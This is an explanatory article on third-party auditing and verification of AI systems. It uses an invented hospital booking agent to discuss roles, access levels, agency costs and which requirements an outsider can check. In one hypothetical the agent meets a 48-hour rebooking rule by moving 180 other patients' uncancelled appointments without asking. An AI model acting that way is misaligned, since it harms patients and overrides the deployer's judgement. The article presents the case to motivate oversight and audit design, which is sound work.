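# Third-party verification of AI systems by parties other than their developers

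## Who specifies, builds, runs and checks an AI system

Third-party verification of an AI system is a check by someone who neither built nor bought it. The checker asks whether the system does what it should, or whether its maker's claims about it are true. Financial auditing, product testing and aircraft certification have used the same idea for decades. In AI the practice is young, and authors still use "audit", "assurance", "verification" and even "third party" to mean different things.

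Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Most current systems are built around a model, a large neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training on data. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, for instance by sending messages or changing entries in a database.

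### A hospital and its booking agent

An invented example shows how the work divides. A hospital loses too many appointments to late cancellations and wants an agent that rebooks them. It writes down four requirements:

- R1: The agent never discloses one patient's record to another person.
- R2: The agent offers a new slot within 48 hours of each cancellation.
- R3: Waiting times do not differ between ethnic groups.
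- R4: The agent acts only in the patient's interest.

The hospital has no engineers for this, so it hires a software vendor. The vendor rents a model from an AI laboratory rather than training one, writes standing instructions for it (the prompt), and connects it to the hospital's calendar and messaging system. An outside auditor checks the finished system before launch.

| Role | What the party does | In the example |
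|---|---|---|
| Specifier | Sets the requirements | The hospital, and the legislators whose privacy law stands behind R1 |
| Model developer | Trains the model | The laboratory |
| Application developer | Builds the model into a working system | The vendor |
| Deployer | Puts the system to use and runs it | The hospital |
| User | Operates the system or talks to it | Booking staff, and patients who answer its messages |
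| Affected person | Bears the consequences, with or without using it | All patients, including those who wait longer because someone else got the slot |
| Verifier | Checks the system or the claims about it | The auditor |

The hospital is both specifier and deployer, and it is also a verifier whenever its own staff test the agent. Such overlap is normal, and ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, allows one entity to hold several roles, as the AI governance company Holistic AI points out. The consultancy Pivot Point Security (2025) lists the standard's six primary roles, which oddly place evaluators and auditors, whose job is to find fault, under "AI partner" with system integrators and data suppliers. *New International Standard for AI Application, Development and Use (ISO/IEC 5339:2024)*, a summary by the law firm CMS, gives a simpler grouping of people who make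 an AI application, people who use it and people affected by it.

Checkers easily overlook people whose only connection to an AI system is that it affects them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by others, which found that many tools concentrate on the technical stages of a project and that tools often treat end-users as an afterthought. The paper's own procedure covers leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities.

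The law attaches duties to roles, so the boundaries between them matter more. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six primary categories of actor in the Act, of which provider and deployer concern the hospital most. In the European Commission's text, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority. A hospital that launches the agent under its own name can therefore count as the provider, although it wrote no code. The vendor fits the description of a "downstream provider" in the role table of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, which uses the term for a company that integrates its own or someone else's AI model into a system. Roles can also change after launch. Article 25 of the Act treats deployers, importers and distributors as providers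 in certain cases, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, tells organisations to determine their role separately for each system.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the companies with the most capable models, distinguishes developers from deployers by what they do to a model's capabilities. A developer trains a model or significantly extends what it can do, and adding tool use can be enough. A vendor that gives a rented model the ability to change a hospital calendar is therefore close to being a developer. According to the paper, an audit of a downstream company, such as this vendor, is fully credible only if the underlying model has had its own audit.

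### What the system must do, and how it does it

A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do. The hospital's specification is R1 to R4. An implementation is how the system is made to do it. Here, that means the laboratory's weights and training data, and the vendor's prompt, code and tools. The two can overlap. *Software requirements are they really a problem*, an early software-engineering paper, describes requirements that range from a bare need ("do payroll") to the details of each subroutine, and reports that systems tend to be seriously deficient when engineers treat all of these alike. R2 specifies an outcome but not a method. If the hospital had required a particular model to scan the cancellation list every hour, it would have begun to prescribe the implementation, and a vendor with a better method could not have used it.

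ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checks against requirements, defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". Patients will expect the agent not to phone them at three in the morning, but because nobody stated that expectation, a verifier who works through R1 to R3 will not look for it. R4 might cover it if the verifier reads "the patient's interest" broadly. ISO/IEC accepts such general requirements alongside detailed ones, and says that inspection relies on professional judgement to determine conformity with them.

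Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is what the people concerned need. In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, Boehm (1984) expressed verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, a textbook extract, still uses these questions.

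A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the agent sends every patient an offer of a new slot within 48 hours, as R2 requires, but the slot is always eleven months away. The specification is at fault, and the hospital has to fix it. If the agent had sent the offers after four days, the vendor would be at fault.

R3 is open to dispute because the hospital has not said whether it means average waits or the longest ones, or whether urgent cases count separately. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a public dispute with a similar cause. It concerned COMPAS, a tool in US criminal justice that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants because its false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders it had marked as high-risk)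 differed by race. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness called calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same chance of reoffending in every group. Both sides used the same underlying data but reached opposite conclusions because they had chosen different specifications.

ISO/IEC defines Boehm's two terms differently when it applies them to claims. Verification confirms a claim about events or results that already exist, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Verification would apply to the vendor's claim that the agent answered half of all cancellations within nine hours during a pilot, and validation to a claim that the agent will cope with a bad flu season. *Frontier AI Auditing* also ties verification to the truth of a specific claim, commitment or property. Boehm's definitions are more useful to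 the hospital because they separate the vendor's mistakes from the hospital's own.

### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC sorts checks by who performs them. A first-party check comes from the organisation that provides the object, such as the laboratory testing its model or the vendor testing its agent. A second-party check comes from someone with a user interest in the object, such as the hospital trying out the agent before paying. A third-party check comes from a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

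Whether a checker is a first, second or third party depends on who controls it, whatever the contract calls it. A consultant who tests the agent on the vendor's behalf and under its control does first-party work, while one who acts for the hospital under the hospital's control does second-party work. The auditor in the example is a third party only if it is free from control by the vendor, the hospital and the laboratory. The standard also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An independent auditor that wants the agent to fail is therefore not impartial.

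Writers on AI use "third party" more loosely than ISO/IEC does. ISO/IEC lists consumer-protection regulators as examples of second parties because they represent the user's interest. But *Frontier AI Auditing* counts pre-release testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as third-party assessment. Kim and colleagues define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include the vendor's own compliance department.

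*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three kinds of outside assessors, who either confirm a developer's tests, test the same safety claims with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer's staff lacks. In ISO/IEC's terms, outside experts who supplement a developer's team under its direction do first-party work. The Forum acknowledges the existing standards and leaves matching its terms to theirs for a later publication.

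### From measurement to certificate

Evaluation is the loosest term for checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it, with or without a pass mark. A tester who holds 10,000 hostile conversations with the agent and finds that it leaks a record in three of them has evaluated it. If someone then compares the result with R1, which allows no leaks, the agent fails verification.

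ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process that gathers relevant information about an object and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. Someone must set those requirements beforehand, or the auditor will not know what to collect. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes independence in its definition of an audit but, like many other works, also uses the term "internal audit" for a company team's examination of the company's own product. Internal audits help a company improve what it builds, but outsiders rarely see the results and place little trust in them. The paper uses the term "auditability" for what makes an audit possible, namely documents, logs and data that an auditor can trace.

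An audit may end with only a report. The formal next step is attestation, ISO/IEC's term for issuing a statement that someone has shown the requirements are met. The statement is called a declaration when the vendor issues it and a certification when a third party does. The ISO/IEC vocabulary has no term for an attestation by the customer. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a certifier is competent and impartial.

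A buyer may assume that a certificate guarantees more than it does. The standard states that the assurance a certificate provides is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the certified object no longer meets the requirements. This matters for the booking agent because the laboratory may replace the underlying model a few months after the audit.

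"Assurance" has two current senses. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses it for the confidence that a sceptical outsider can place in an audit's conclusions. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, which rise as auditors directly check more of the company's statements instead of taking them on trust. Kim and colleagues borrow the word from business accounting and use it for an activity that examines the processes behind a system as well as its outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. They use "audit" for an examination of outcomes that happens mostly after deployment and has a more punitive purpose, but concede that other authors call all of this auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* also uses the term broadly, for audits that cover a company's practices and continue over time, so the two papers differ more in terminology than in the work they describe.

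### Four kinds of access

What a verifier can establish depends partly on its access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the verifier can only send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access lets the verifier inspect the weights and the activations, which are the values that pass through the network as it runs. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, documentation, source code and internal test results.

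Sources define these categories differently. Casper and colleagues classify training data as outside-the-box access, while the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* includes it in white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically does not extend to training data. Readers therefore learn little from an auditor's report of "white-box access" unless it lists the actual materials. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know both the auditor's access and methods to interpret an audit properly.

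According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams usually have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and outside researchers and ordinary users have black-box access. Regulators have grey-box or white-box access.

In the hospital's case, the division of labour also limits what the auditor can see. The vendor can show the auditor its prompt, its code and the agent's logs, but not the weights or the training data, because it rents the model and has never had them. Only the laboratory can give access to those, and its contract is with the vendor.

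## Why the party that sets requirements is often not the builder

One party usually knows what it needs from an AI system, another knows how to build it, and others have the authority or moral standing to set limits on it.

### Where the separation comes from

A hospital knows better than the vendor writing its software which delays harm patients. AI laboratories face the same gap in knowledge when they test their own models. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a laboratory needs a specialist to identify the steps that would defeat an amateur. Without one, it may test general microbiology instead. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified subjects.

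Legislators and standards bodies write rules for systems they do not build, and these rules can be stricter or laxer than the ones developers set for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares the safety policies of large developers with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. All of them fully cover information security, but only the EU code fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended system behaviour. The state laws omit harms such as emotional dependence on AI, which the company policies and the EU code partly cover.

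A company that builds on a rented model also takes on requirements written by the model's developer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how this works for the Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave. Some rules are defaults that application developers and users can change, and others are fixed. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives the example of an application developer who instructs the model to answer only with a single haiku. If a user then asks for three to choose from, the model must still write only one to comply with the Model Spec. Similarly, the hospital's vendor can instruct its rented model to put R1 above a caller's request for someone else's record, but it cannot switch off the laboratory's fixed rules.

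People who never sign a contract also have a claim to set limits on AI systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that some things people value, such as fair treatment, cannot be fully traded in markets. They mention Google's image software, which labelled Black people as gorillas. The people it insulted had no part in specifying it. OpenAI invites public comment on its Model Spec and reports that many changes came from those comments, but its own staff approve the final text.

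### When the developer writes its own specification

The Model Spec is also the clearest case of a developer that specifies its own product. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation", because it describes the intended behaviour and leaves out the training recipe. The company usually aims for the spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, so some mismatches are planned. Others arise because training accidentally taught the wrong behaviour, could not cover every situation, or led a model to give right answers for reasons that fail in new situations.

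Once a specification is published, anyone who can use the model can send it prompts and compare the answers with the text. Guo and Wolfe's test suite, which OpenAI released in March 2026, does this with 596 prompts on 225 clauses of the Model Spec. The model GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what would count as compliance. A median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

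Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur. Older models also scored lower partly because OpenAI wrote some of the rules after training them. The grader was also the highest-scoring model, which is another reason for caution. The researchers compared the grading notes with human judgements, which reduces this worry, and an outsider could reduce it further by repeating the test with another company's model as the grader. The suite covers only text conversations and mostly everyday requests. OpenAI tests the behaviour of agents internally, so the hospital can learn little from the public scores about a model that edits calendars.

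A verifier cannot check every commitment in OpenAI's Model Spec by talking to the model. OpenAI promises to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time spent in the product where that does not benefit the user. It also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. A slanted answer would be suspicious but could have an innocent cause, and even many fair answers would not reveal what the company had rewarded in training. To check these promises, a verifier would need training records, the hidden instructions and probably interviews with staff.

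Anthropic's specification for its Claude models raises the same difficulty, because the company makes claims about how it uses the document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that the text plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Anthropic concedes in its announcement that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that the constitution gives little context on how it is used in training. An outsider can test whether Claude refuses to help with biological weapons, which the constitution forbids outright, but cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it came from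 the constitution, from other training or from a separate filter.

Even a perfect score on such tests would not show whether the developer wants the right things, and the people who wrote the specification are poorly placed to judge that on their own.

### What the separation costs

Economists have studied the problems of delegated work for decades. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) to perform a service that involves some delegated decisions. The hospital is a principal in this sense and the vendor is its agent, although "contractor" is the safer word here because "agent" already means the AI system. A contractor with interests of its own will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling divide the resulting cost into three parts:

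agency cost = monitoring cost + bonding cost + residual loss

The hospital incurs monitoring costs when it pays people to check the vendor's work. The vendor incurs bonding costs when it spends money to guarantee its good conduct, for example by promising to compensate patients whose records leak. The residual loss is the harm that remains because the vendor's decisions still differ from those that would serve the hospital best. More monitoring is worthwhile only while it reduces the residual loss by more than it costs. The vendor also depends on the laboratory, so a second set of agency costs arises between those two.

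Contractors can hide both what they know and what they do. Suppose the vendor knows that its software confuses patients who share a telephone number and would take months to repair. If the vendor signs the contract without mentioning this, the hospital faces hidden information. If the vendor later promises a thousand test conversations and runs fifty, the hospital faces hidden action. Economists call the resulting problems adverse selection and moral hazard, respectively (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield).

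*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how hidden information can destroy a market. In its model, the quality x of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should change hands. But buyers cannot observe x. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, less than the price. At a price of 1, the average car on offer is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of better cars stop selling, and the average car is worth only 0.56. Buyers would overpay on average at any price above zero, so no cars are sold.

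The complete collapse in Akerlof's example depends on the numbers he chose. If buyers valued each car at more than twice what its owner did, trade would survive. Buyers of AI systems can also run trials, which his car buyers could not. A milder version of the problem is more plausible for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes careful developers paying for safety work while less careful ones make similar claims at lower cost. A hospital that cannot tell the two apart has little reason to pay the careful developer's higher price.

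Outside audits are only one remedy. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. A guarantee would work well for R2, because the hospital can see when an offer arrives late and claim its money back. It would work badly for R3, because patients can't tell from one appointment that one ethnic group waits longer than another, so nobody would make a claim unless someone had first compared the records.

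### A gap in the hospital's contract

A contract cannot cover every case, even when both sides are honest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It has no term for what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Such gaps can arise because nobody thought of the case, because drafting or enforcing another term would cost too much, or because a court could not observe or verify the relevant facts.

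Suppose the hospital responds to the offers of slots eleven months away by amending R2 to require that each new slot fall within 30 days. A senior doctor then falls ill, and the hospital cancels 300 appointments. The calendar has only 120 free slots in the next 30 days. The agent frees another 180 by moving other doctors' patients, whose appointments had not been cancelled, to dates in the following season. All 300 patients receive an offer in time, so the agent has met R2. It has disclosed no records, and if the moves fall evenly across ethnic groups, it has also met R3. R4 requires the agent to act only in "the patient's interest", but the contract does not say whose interest counts when two patients' interests conflict.

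A human booking clerk would probably have asked a manager first. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain the difference with a robot whose designers reward it only for carrying boxes across a room. The robot knocks over any vase in its path. A human worker with the same written contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to the contract and she expects to pay for the damage or lose her job if she ignores them. The difference is smaller for models that developers train on general guidance about conduct. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, includes guidance on side effects, such as preferring reversible actions and avoiding bad surprises. The hospital would still have to test whether its agent leaves the 180 patients alone.

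The hospital could add a rule that the agent never moves an appointment nobody has cancelled. That would also block sensible swaps, such as postponing a routine check-up to see a patient with suspected cancer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe other ways to handle gaps in a contract. The parties can leave a term open and renegotiate when they know more, or let a court or arbitrator fill it in. They can also agree in advance who decides when the contract doesn't cover a case. In the economic models that the paper reviews, this authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the joint result. Here that is the hospital, which knows how urgent each case is. A rule that the agent must stop and ask whenever free slots run out would cover many cases nobody has foreseen, but it would give booking staff extra work on their worst days.

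Payment can widen the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite earlier economic work on teachers, who may focus on test preparation at the expense of skills that are harder to measure if they are paid a bonus for test scores. Similarly, a bonus for offers made within 48 hours would reward the vendor for what is easy to count in R2 and draw effort away from R4. A fixed fee is sometimes better, even though it gives the vendor less reason to be fast.

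A useful auditor would pass the agent on R2 and still report the 180 moved appointments to the hospital.

### The argument for an outside check

All this gives the hospital reason to want checks, but it could run them itself or rely on the developer's tests. The case for a third party rests on four premises:

1. The developer gains from a favourable finding.
2. Others cannot see the evidence that the developer sees.
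3. The developer's tests rest on its own assumptions.
4. People who did not choose the risk bear part of it.

Developers compete on speed and capability while also deciding when a system is too risky to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how this puts pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a product early, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about manufacturers that certify their own work. But developers' interests are mixed, because they also lose heavily when a product fails and so have reason to look for faults. Jensen and Meckling even use their theory to explain why managers voluntarily hire independent auditors. The fear of failure works best for faults that customers will notice and trace to the company. It is weaker for slow or scattered harms, and weaker still when competitors share the damage, as they did after the Chinese milk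 scandal of 2008, when distrust spread from company to company. An outside verifier can have mixed interests too, especially if the developer pays its fee.

The developer could publish more, as OpenAI did with its test suite, but some details would help attackers and others need an expert to interpret them. A confidential audit avoids both problems, but every outsider with access could leak information. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors only the information they need and protect training data and model weights. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which examines outside checks on whether companies follow their own safety policies, lists information security among the main risks, along with cost and damage to reputation. It concludes that practices from other industries can partly mitigate these risks. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage, who co-founded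 the non-profit to promote such audits, raises the possibility of holding discussions on company premises and giving auditors company laptops, though he presents these measures as questions still to work through. The risk of leaks is a good reason to restrict what auditors can copy or take away, but it does not make a developer's unseen evidence more convincing to outsiders.

A team that overlooked a danger when building a system may overlook it again when writing the tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who rerun a developer's tests often find subtle but important problems, such as coding errors, biased scoring or results that change with small differences in wording. The Forum rightly adds that outside assessment complements internal work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* agrees that audits complement internal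 safety practices, but the two differ over who controls the check. The Forum describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should be able to set their own criteria. The Forum also accepts that a sufficiently independent internal team can bring a fresh method. Shared assumptions are therefore a reason to use different testers, and it is important that some of them come from outside because the developer has mixed interests.

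A patient who loses an appointment when the agent reshuffles the schedule bears the risk of a contract they never agreed to and cannot cancel. Protecting such people is arguably the job of elected governments, which can write laws and test systems themselves. Governments already test some models before release, and developers have fixed problems that these tests found. But *Frontier AI Auditing* questions whether most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, and proposes private auditors under public supervision. If neither the law nor the contract protects the patients whose appointments the agent moves, an auditor who checks only against those documents won't protect them either. Affected people therefore need a say in the specification as well as someone to check it.

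Cost and delay remain objections even if all four premises hold. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that fully replicating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that some of the cost will never disappear. It also warns that careful companies will be at a disadvantage if only they pay it, and that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. But without a shared audit, every hospital that rents the same model would have to pay to investigate it alone. One audit could serve all of them, and each hospital would need to check only its own prompt, tools and calendar. The saving is largest for widely used models. For a tool that one clinic uses to sort its stationery orders, an outside audit would probably cost more than any harm it could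 prevent.

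## Which requirements an outsider can check

An auditor can check a requirement only if breaking it would leave evidence the auditor can obtain. That depends partly on access to the system and partly on how the requirement is worded. If the booking agent texts one patient's test results to another, that message alone proves a breach of R1. R4, which requires the agent to act only in the patient's interest, is harder to check because a proper message can still serve some other purpose.

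Researchers argued over this problem in the 1990s. They wanted programs from different companies to negotiate and trade with one another, which required a common language, but they disagreed about whether the meaning of a message should depend on what its sender believes.

### Messages defined by belief

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, published a standard set of message types for such programs. Its *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) defines "inform", the type for stating a fact, by three conditions on the sender. The sender believes the statement, intends the receiver to believe it too, and does not already believe that the receiver has any knowledge of whether it is true. Any agent that uses "inform" must use it in this sense.

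Suppose the booking agent informs a patient that her appointment on 14 March is confirmed. An auditor can compare the message with the calendar, but a match does not show that the agent believed the message, because it might have guessed. The third condition also has the odd effect that the agent breaks the definition if it reminds the patient of an appointment it believes she remembers.

FIPA treats promises similarly. An agent that sends "agree" tells the receiver that it intends to do something once a stated condition holds. If the agent has that intention when it sends the message, it has used "agree" correctly, even if it never acts.

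*Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) formally defines the verification problem as determining whether a program respects a language's defined meanings whenever it communicates in that language. Checking the grammar of the messages is trivial. To check their meaning, the verifier treats conditions such as FIPA's as a specification for the sender's program and tries to prove that the program meets it. FIPA's conditions refer to the sender's beliefs and intentions, and nobody knew how to attribute these to a program, so even an auditor with the complete source code could not begin the proof.

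Wooldridge's own language replaces belief with a form of knowledge that has an exact definition for any program. An agent's local state consists of its current position in its program and the contents of its memory. Two states of the whole system look the same to agent i if i's local state is the same in both. The definition is then:

K(i, φ) is true in state g if φ is true in every state that looks the same to i as g does.

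Here K(i, φ) means that agent i knows φ. Suppose the booking agent copies the calendar at 9:00 and confirms a slot from its copy at 9:10. A receptionist could have given the slot away at 9:05 without changing the agent's memory, so the agent does not know that the slot is free, even if it is. To comply with Wooldridge's version of "inform", the agent would have to reserve the slot in the calendar before sending the confirmation.

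A false statement always violates this definition, because the actual state is one of those that look the same to the agent. An outsider can therefore prove some breaches without seeing the program, by showing that the slot was not free. Proving compliance takes much more. Wooldridge's method translates the programs of all the agents in the system into logical formulas that describe every possible run, then derives the requirement from those formulas. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) later applied model checking, in which software automatically checks whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a formula about its behaviour over time. They used a programming language with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which the verifier can inspect.

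Belief can even be the better thing to check in a program of that kind. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) argues that the most important part of verifying complex decisions is showing that the controlling agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. The verifier examines the agent's choices given its beliefs and needs no model of the outside world. The hospital could then tell an agent that knowingly double-books from one misled by a faulty calendar. But the vendor's agent runs on a language model, whose program contains no list of its beliefs. Trying to read them from the model's activations requires white-box access, which neither the vendor nor its auditor has.

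### Messages defined by commitment

Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected that communication is public while beliefs are private. If agents come from many companies, an observer cannot verify their beliefs without access to their internal construction, and even full details of the construction do not determine a unique set of beliefs. Singh therefore defined each message type by the commitments that the sender takes on. An agent that informs another of a fact commits itself to three claims:

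- The statement is true.
- The sender believes it.
- The sender has reason to know it.

The receiver can challenge any of these, but they are not equally easy to check. The patient can test the truth of a confirmation by turning up on 14 March. Singh concedes that insincerity may go undetected unless the sender reveals it, for example by contradicting itself. The sender is still committed to the truth of its statement. At an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the person intended, and a click on "submit" in an online shop authorises the charge. A patient can likewise hold the hospital to a confirmation without knowing what the agent believed.

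Venkatraman and Singh, in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, built a method on this idea for checking agents whose designs may be trade secrets. In their notation, a commitment names a debtor, a creditor, the group within which it applies, and what the debtor has committed to. Many promises also depend on an "if". For the booking agent, it is convenient to leave the group unstated and write the "if" separately:

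C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

Suppose the agent offers a patient a slot at 10:20 on 14 March and she accepts. The agent replies, "Your appointment is confirmed. Please check in by 10:10." This message creates a commitment:

C(hospital, patient, she checks in by 10:10 on 14 March, a doctor sees her by 11:00 that day)

The hospital is the debtor because the agent acts on its behalf. The 11:00 limit does not appear in the message, so the hospital must have set it as a general rule. Without a limit, the patient could wait all afternoon and nobody could say when the hospital had broken its promise.

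Suppose she checks in at 10:05. The hospital fulfills the commitment if a doctor sees her at 10:40 and violates it if she is still waiting after 11:00. If she arrives at 10:30, she has not met the condition, so the hospital owes her nothing under this commitment. She can also release the hospital by telling the agent that she no longer needs the appointment.

The hospital may also cancel, but cancelling does not always end its duties. Venkatraman and Singh allow for rules under which cancelling one commitment creates another. R2 is such a rule, because a hospital that cancels must then offer the patient a new slot within 48 hours.

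To check all this, an auditor needs the messages and the times of check-in and consultation, but not the agent's program. Venkatraman and Singh's method builds a model of a run from the messages that one or more parties sent and received, then tests whether the run satisfies the commitments. A breach proves that the system does not comply with the protocol, but a run without one proves only that the system complied on that occasion, because an agent may act differently in other circumstances.

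What an observer can establish also depends on which messages it sees. In Venkatraman and Singh's main example, a fish auction, the auctioneer must sell at the announced price if exactly one bidder says yes. A bidder who says yes and gets no fish cannot ordinarily tell whether the auctioneer cheated, because the auctioneer would not have had to sell if a second bidder had also said yes. Similarly, if the agent at the hospital offers one slot to five patients and promises it to whoever accepts first, a patient who is told the slot has gone cannot tell whether anyone was faster. The five patients could pool their messages, which the method permits, or an auditor could collect the messages for them.

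The method assumes that messages arrive reliably and that nobody forges their timestamps, which is a large assumption when the hospital or the vendor keeps the records and would suffer from a bad result. An auditor could compare the agent's log with the phone company's delivery records. The timestamps count steps, not hours, so they show the order of some events but not how much time passed between them. To check R2, the auditor needs an ordinary clock that nobody at the hospital can secretly set back.

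### What would refute each requirement

A trace is an ordered record of what a system did. Computer scientists call a requirement a safety property if it rules out some bad event, whether or not that event could injure anyone. Whenever a system breaks a safety property, a finite trace is enough to show the breach, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite trace can refute a pure liveness property, because every finite trace could still continue in a way that satisfies it.

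Wooldridge's language has both safety and liveness rules. One safety rule is that an agent may carry out a "receive" instruction only after another agent has sent the corresponding message. Another rule, which Wooldridge classes as a liveness property, is that the recipient must eventually receive every message an agent sends.

If R2 required only that the agent offer a new slot after each cancellation, it would be a liveness property. However long a patient had waited, they could not prove a breach from the record, because the agent might still make the offer later. The 48-hour deadline makes R2 a safety property, so a trace with a cancellation at noon on Monday and no offer by noon on Wednesday is enough to prove a breach.

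An outsider with access to the program can sometimes check a requirement that has no deadline. If the vendor's code deletes unprocessed cancellations after a week, an engineer who reads it can show that some patients will never receive an offer. But deadlines have a drawback, since R2 doesn't specify what the agent must do for a patient once the 48 hours have passed. The hospital could add a fallback duty, such as a call from booking staff by the end of the next working day.

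R1 has to be stated as a requirement on pairs of traces. If two runs differ only in other patients' records, the caller must receive the same answers in both. A single message containing someone else's test results is enough to refute R1, as it would be for a simple safety property, but other leaks appear only when replies are compared. Suppose a caller asks about his neighbour's appointments, and the agent replies "I can't help with that" if the neighbour is a patient and "I can't find that name" if he is not. Neither reply quotes a record, yet a caller who tries a few names, including invented ones, can work out who attends the clinic.

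Requirements on a whole set of traces are called hyperproperties. An auditor can show that the agent violates this version of R1 with two conversations, but only by running the agent on test databases that differ in a single patient's record. Taken literally, the requirement would also stop the agent from doing its job, because the free slots depend on other people's appointments. The hospital would have to specify that the agent may reveal which slots are free but not who has the others.

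Under R3, waiting times do not differ between ethnic groups, so one patient's wait cannot refute it. If the hospital means the waits it recorded last year, complete records are enough to determine whether R3 is true. If it means how the agent tends to treat patients, last year's records are only a sample, and a difference between groups may be due to chance. Evidence can then make R3 less plausible, and how much less depends on the number of patients, but it cannot strictly refute R3. The hospital also needs to set a tolerance, since two groups will almost never have exactly the same average wait.

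An auditor could also change only the ethnicity in a test patient's file and see whether the agent offers a different slot. This test catches an agent that reacts to the ethnicity field, but misses a difference that arises because the agent writes only in English and patients who read English poorly reply later.

| Requirement | Kind | What would refute it | What the verifier must see |
|---|---|---|---|
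| R1, a record in a message | Safety | One message | Messages and the records behind them |
| R1, disclosure by comparison | Set of traces | Two runs with different answers | A test system whose records the verifier can change |
| R2 without a deadline | Liveness | No finite trace | The program |
| R2 with 48 hours | Safety | One missed deadline | A log with reliable times |
| R3 as a tendency | Statistical | Nothing outright, though a large difference counts against it | Waits, ethnicity and urgency for many patients |
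| R4 as a claim about purpose | Inner state | No message on its own | The agent's inner workings, if anyone can interpret them |

### Rewriting R4 as duties

The hospital can keep R4 as a statement of its aim and add duties whose breach would leave a record:

- R4a: The agent never moves or cancels an appointment unless the patient has agreed or a named doctor has approved the change.
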